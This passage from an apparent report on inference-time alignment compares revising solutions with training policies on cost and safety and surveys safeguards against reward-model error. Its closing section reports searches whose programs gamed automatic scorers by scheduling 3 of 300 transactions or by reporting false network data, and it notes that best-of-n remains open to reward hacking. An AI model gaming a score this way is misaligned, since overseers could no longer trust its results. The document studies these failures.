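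An outside check on quality can expose a shared error, but a guarantee requires a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how far selection can go wrong and calculated it from 80 pairs of answers to problems with known solutions. The limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs.

Guided revision can also use several models, as Defresne and colleagues do when choosing their questions. When a language model judges its own revisions, giving it different histories as author and as judge may also make its errors in the two roles less similar.

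### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | What it needs | Error it addresses | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh comparisons | New judgements of the latest outputs | Wrong scores for outputs unlike earlier ones | Both |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Many samples, scores within a known range, a tuned β | Large errors on rare answers | Direct optimisation, when selecting outputs |
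| Caution | Unlabelled typical answers, access to the reward model's internal features | Wrong scores for unfamiliar answers | Direct optimisation, when selecting outputs; could also screen revised drafts |
| HedgeTune | Answers with both learned scores and true quality | Any error visible in the labelled answers, including shared ones | Direct optimisation, when selecting outputs |
| Several reward models | Separately trained models, ideally with different pretraining | Errors that the models do not share | Both |
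| KL penalty or budget | A reference policy and a chosen limit | Errors on answers the reference policy rarely gives | Direct optimisation |
| Acquisition function that allows for uncertainty | Margins of error, an expert who keeps answering | Gaps in the comparisons | Guided revision |
| Different histories for judge and author | Separate contexts for the two roles | Misreadings that both roles share | Guided revision |

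## When is revising each solution better than training on the reward model?

Several of these safeguards suit only one of the two approaches, so the choice between revising solutions and training a policy affects safety as well as cost. The main practical differences are:

| | Revising each solution | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | Dozens per problem if an expert guides the search, or one reward model for all problems | Usually thousands, mostly in advance |
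| Computation per solution | Several drafts and their scores | One answer |
| Number of problems | Suits a few | Suits many |
| Testing candidates | Dozens of tests per problem | Many thousands of tests during training |
| Changing preferences later | Takes effect with the next solution | Requires more training |
| Human check before use | Usual if an expert guides the search | Rare for individual answers |

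### When does training pay for itself?

Suppose a company wants a language model to answer customers in a style its experts prefer. The experts make 27,000 comparisons to train a reward model, at ten seconds each and $40 an hour, which costs $3,000. Training a policy on that reward model costs another $6,000. These prices are made up, but *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of revision. On competition mathematics, the low-cost model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.051 per problem when it answered once and $0.096 when it also criticised and revised its answer, so revision added $0.045 per problem.

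If both approaches use the same reward model and produce equally good answers, the $3,000 cancels out:

break-even point = $6,000 / $0.045 ≈ 133,000 answers

Revision is cheaper than training only below that number of answers, and the number depends heavily on how much work each revision involves. On programming problems, revision added only $0.004 per answer, which would put the break-even point at 1.5 million answers. Writing 15 full drafts at the mathematics price would add about $0.71 per answer and lower the break-even point to 8,400. The earlier comparison of test-time preference optimisation with DPO implied a break-even point of about 7,800 prompts, counting computation alone.

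An expert's time costs far more than the extra drafts. If she spends 15 minutes guiding each search, that adds $10 per problem. Her answers replace the reward model, so training has to recover the full $9,000, which takes 900 problems. Expensive tests can make revision the cheaper option again. Suppose each car search needs 40 crash simulations at $5 each, so that it costs $210 including the engineer's time. A training step that tests 2,048 designs would cost over $10,000, so a hundred steps would cost as much as about 4,900 searches.

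Now suppose the company serves 50 clients, each of whom needs 10,000 answers. The table shows the total cost if the clients have the same preferences and if they don't.

| | Training | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| All clients share one reward model | $9,000 | $25,500 |
| Each client needs its own reward model | $450,000 | $172,500 |
| Each client's written remarks replace the reward model for revision | $450,000 | $22,500 |

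If each client had different preferences, training would pay off only after 133,000 answers for that client, or 200,000 if written remarks were enough for revision. A client whose preferences changed every three months would need that many answers each quarter. If the company could adapt a shared policy to each client for $600 instead of $6,000, the threshold of 133,000 would fall to about 13,300.

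Equal quality is a strong assumption. In the mathematics test, where Flash criticised its own work without a preference model, revision raised its score from 46 to 48 correct answers out of 60, at a cost of $1.35 per additional correct answer. A single answer from Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, cost $0.103, slightly more than a revised answer from Flash, and was right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for Flash's revised answers. Switching to a better model may therefore work better than either revising a weaker model's answers or training it.

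### Should preferences go in before or after training?

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes a more general case for applying preferences late. His main result concerns models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is acceptable. Developers can build a user's priorities into training by penalising some errors more than others. Or they can train the model only to give accurate probabilities, and let the user choose the threshold for acting. The argument has four steps:

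1. Learning to tell cases apart is costly, so training stops short of perfect accuracy.
2. Building in preferences reduces the benefit of telling cases apart.
3. The model therefore learns less, and its probabilities cluster more closely around the average.
4. More informative probabilities never hurt someone who uses them optimally, so training without preferences is at least as good for every such user.

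For example, suppose the user loses 3 points for showing a bad answer and 1 point for withholding a good one. The user should show an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Half of all answers are good, and a model trained without preferences gives half of the answers an 80% probability of being good and the rest 20%. The user shows the first group and loses 0.4 points per answer on average. If built-in preferences change these probabilities to 70% and 30%, no answer reaches 75%, so the user withholds them all and the average loss rises to 0.5.

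Step 2 is an assumption that can fail. Developers usually build in preferences by giving the two kinds of error different weights, here in the ratio 3 to 1. Gans's formula implies that step 2 holds if the weights are 1 and ⅓, but that if they are 3 and 1, building in preferences makes it more worthwhile to tell cases apart, rather than less. Both pairs express the same priorities, but the larger weights make every error count three times as much relative to the cost of learning. Gans acknowledges that the condition fails for some common weightings, so developers need to check it.

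The proof also assumes that one of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other in every respect, and that people can use probabilities without effort. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident, well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. He proves that building preferences into the training is better when the effort this saves people is worth more than the information it loses. A simpler display, such as a few risk categories, might save the same effort without changing the training.

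Gans analyses RLHF separately because it changes both what a model writes and how people use its output. He shows that if the reward is correct and the goal is fixed, RLHF does at least as well as the original policy's ordinary answers. This does not show that training is the best choice, because selection and revision can also improve on those answers. If the goal may change, a strongly trained policy does worse on average than an ideal system that learns the current goal and then picks the best of all possible answers. But Gans assumes that this system has the true scores and that its search uses no resources.

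A real system has to find a good answer before it can select it. Suppose 10% of a policy's summaries are in plain language, and training for technical detail cuts this to 0.1%. If a new client prefers plain language, 16 samples from the original policy will include a suitable summary 81% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the trained policy. But if the original policy wrote plainly only once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples would almost never include a suitable summary. Gans describes training as a way of doing the search in advance, which suits services that must answer quickly. A flawed reward would distort selection as well as training, so his argument for applying preferences late is that it allows flexibility, not that it avoids over-optimisation.

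### Is it better to revise or start again?

A developer who decides against training can use the same computation to generate new solutions instead of revising existing ones. In recent tests, revision worked better when quality built up through many small improvements, and new attempts worked better when the model could already produce a good answer in one try.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three search methods that repeatedly revised the best programs with writing each program from scratch. A language model wrote the programs for two geometry problems and three computing tasks, and an automatic scorer rated them. A revision used about six times as many tokens as a fresh attempt, mainly because its prompt included earlier programs. The table gives the range of revision's lead across the three methods, after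 the researchers removed programs that cheated the scorer.

| Task | Tokens per revision, relative to a fresh attempt | Lead with equal numbers of programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle is as large as possible | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Packing circles in a square | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
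| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Revision had a large lead only on the triangle problem, where revising a good solution kept improving it. Counting tokens reduced the average lead only slightly, from 9% to 7%. Revision was still improving when the comparison ended, while fresh attempts had mostly levelled off, so a larger budget might favour revision. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that fresh attempts level off because, once they have solved the easy problems, each further problem can require exponentially more samples.

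Developers can also divide their budget between more starting points and more rounds of revision. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best split depended on the task, the search method and the total budget.

Results conflict on whether revising a solution works better than making independent attempts at reasoning questions. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two with equal token budgets on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and found that revision did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on a 30-question mathematics competition, where one model got 76.7% right with revision and 30.0% with independent attempts. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found that independent attempts did better on the same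 competition and on programming problems.

The limit on thinking probably explains much of the conflict. Sharma and Chopra allowed 4,096 tokens per attempt, which may be too few to finish a hard problem. A revision can continue unfinished work, while an independent attempt has to start over. Gu and colleagues set no such limit. Their models thought less once they could see an earlier answer, and often repeated it. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code barely changed accuracy, which largely ruled out longer prompts as the cause. But the researchers matched the number of solutions, not tokens, so revision also received less computation.

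The type of task matters too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares spending a fixed token budget on one long attempt with splitting it between several shorter ones. Splitting the budget helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions, and least on tasks where the model used tools in an environment that kept its earlier changes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. A preference model's score is less reliable feedback than a correct answer key.

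Revision without reliable feedback can do harm. When Flash reviewed its own progress every two steps on 160 tasks in everyday apps, the number it completed fell from 78 to 55. Yang and colleagues also found that Flash solved 48 mathematics problems with revision and 47 by choosing between two fresh answers, at almost equal cost. Choosing among three fresh answers raised the number to 52 but cost $0.176 per problem.

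Outside mathematics and programming questions, two studies favour revision, but neither accounts for all the computation used. *UniT* (2026) reports that four images made in sequence matched the best of ten independent ones, but it leaves out the computation needed for selection. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), programs for controlling mobile networks kept improving over 64 proposals when the search used feedback, while fresh attempts gained little after the first few. Both methods were given the same number of proposals, but each revision may have used several times as many tokens as a fresh attempt.

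### Revising the reward instead of the solution

A language model can also revise the reward and let an existing solver find the solutions. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, designed this method for organisations that trust their solver but have new priorities. In their main example, a health programme phones pregnant women, and its solver chooses whom to call so that as many as possible stay engaged with care. A manager then asks in ordinary words for slightly more calls to one group, such as women with low incomes. Each round has four steps:

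1. The language model writes a small bonus or penalty for each level of income, education and age.
2. The solver adds these numbers to its usual reward and plans the calls.
3. A program compares engagement and each group's share of calls with the previous round.
4. The program turns the comparison into written advice and adds it to the language model's next prompt.

Xiong and Tambe prove that this process converges to a Pareto-optimal plan, which no other plan beats on both engagement and the preference. They assume that the solver always finds the best plan, that the measure of how far a plan departs from the preference is convex, and that the written advice points in the right direction on average.

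The assumption about the advice is the most doubtful. In one published log, older women already received 53.3% of calls, above the target of 50%. The program still advised a larger bonus to reach 50%, and the language model returned the same numbers as before. The guarantee is also little evidence that the manager will be satisfied, because a plan that maximises engagement and ignores her request can also be Pareto-optimal.

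In simulations with 800 women and up to 400 calls per round, the share of calls to women with low incomes rose from 22% to 75%, and engagement fell somewhat. Half of the women had low incomes and the request was to favour them only slightly, so the method seems to have overshot. Over five rounds, its results were steadier than those of DLM, an earlier method in which a language model writes the entire reward. No real managers or patients took part.

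Each revised reward guides every call in the plan, so planning for more women takes no more language-model computation. The manager can also read the six numbers and set them back to zero.

*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) combines training and search by leaving the main language model unchanged and training a small guidance model on preferences to adjust the probability of each next token. On tasks including mathematics and sentiment, this worked about as well as a similar method given the true reward, and better than that method with a learned reward. A company could train one guidance model per client, which might cost less than retraining the main model but would add computation to every answer.

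### Is revision safer because it leaves the weights unchanged?

Revising each solution leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so a developer who discovers a faulty preference model can remove it and the next answer will come from the original policy. A bad revision may also affect only one solution, and an expert who guides the search can reject it before anyone uses it.

But a search can exploit errors in a score without changing any weights. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that well-tuned best-of-*n* sampling is optimal for win rate under certain conditions, but is still open to reward hacking. The paper also proposes a variant that provably removes the hacking in the setting it studies.

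In a search for transaction schedules, Oved and colleagues found a program that scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this trick, because the search kept building on programs that scored well.

Inspection catches such errors only if the inspector checks the right thing. Counting the scheduled transactions was enough to expose that trick. In the data-transfer task, some programs returned plans that delivered all the data but included false information about the network, and the scorer used that information to calculate the plans' cost. Rerunning the programs gave the same low cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

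Checking every result also becomes impractical at scale, since a person spending 30 seconds on each answer would need about 83 hours to check 10,000. Developers can test a trained policy on thousands of prompts before release and restore an earlier version if it fails, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With revision, they can test the procedure in advance, but each new search may still find an error that the tests missed. Restoring the old policy or removing the preference model cannot undo actions people have already taken on a bad answer.
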